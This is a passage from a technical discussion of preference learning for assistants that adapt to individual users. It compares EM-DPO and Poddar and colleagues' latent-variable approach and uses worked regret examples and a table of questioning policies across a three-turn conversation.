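Some of these methods already contain part of what an adaptive assistant needs. The first step of EM-DPO is the same Bayes update that a reward-mixing learner uses, except that it uses choices instead of rewards. An assistant could start each conversation with the population shares of each type and update them after every reaction. Chidambaram and colleagues instead use their single compromise policy when the type is unknown, and it does not adapt during the conversation.

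In the summary example, choosing randomly between short and long summaries on each of two turns leaves types A and B with a total regret of 4 each. Suppose the assistant instead picks a length at random for the first turn, repeats it if the user values it at 4, and otherwise switches. Types A and B then get 8 if the first guess is right and 4 if it is wrong, so their average regret is 2. Type C's regret is also 2, so reacting to the user halves the largest regret without favoring any type.

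Poddar and colleagues come closer to testing adaptation in simulated robot tasks, such as a maze where the robot has to reach the goal that a particular user prefers. The user first labels a few comparisons, the encoder estimates z, and the robot acts on that estimate. The researchers also let the learner choose its questions by picking, from many possible sets of comparisons, the one whose answers should reveal the most about z. This achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

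However, the questions all come before the task and do not reduce the reward. The robot does not update its estimate once it starts to act. It also draws one value of z from the estimated distribution and acts as if that value were correct. With one step left in world X and no evidence about the type, it would play a or b, for an expected reward of 0.5. The best choice is c, which gives 0.6 whatever the type.

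Comparisons also don't put different users' rewards on a common scale. Poddar and colleagues address this by replacing each state's reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that state to others. This improved results in their robot tasks, but summing these probabilities over several steps can favor a different policy than summing the original rewards.

Poddar and colleagues tested only reward models in their language experiments. They suggest that their way of choosing questions could also work for chat assistants. Kim and Kim acknowledge that labeling comparisons in advance may burden users, and they leave learning from natural conversations to future work.

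Predicting a user's next choice from earlier ones does test part of the theory, because it depends on the links between one person's answers. It does not test whether an assistant knows when to try something, or ask a question, for the sake of what it will learn. To see the difference, take the assistant from the first example, where 58% of users want long answers and an answer satisfies a user with probability 0.8 if it is the right length and 0.3 if not. In a three-turn conversation, four policies would satisfy the user this many times on average:

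| Policy | First turn | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Always give a long answer | 0.59 | 1.77 |
| Start with a long answer, then follow the evidence | 0.59 | 1.96 |
| Spend the first turn asking which length the user wants | 0 | 1.60 |
| Give a long answer and ask in the same turn | 0.59 | 2.19 |

The last two rows assume that users answer truthfully and don't mind the question. Asking alongside an answer is the best policy here, and asking first is the worst because it takes a third of the conversation. A test that scored only the first response would give three of the four policies the same result.
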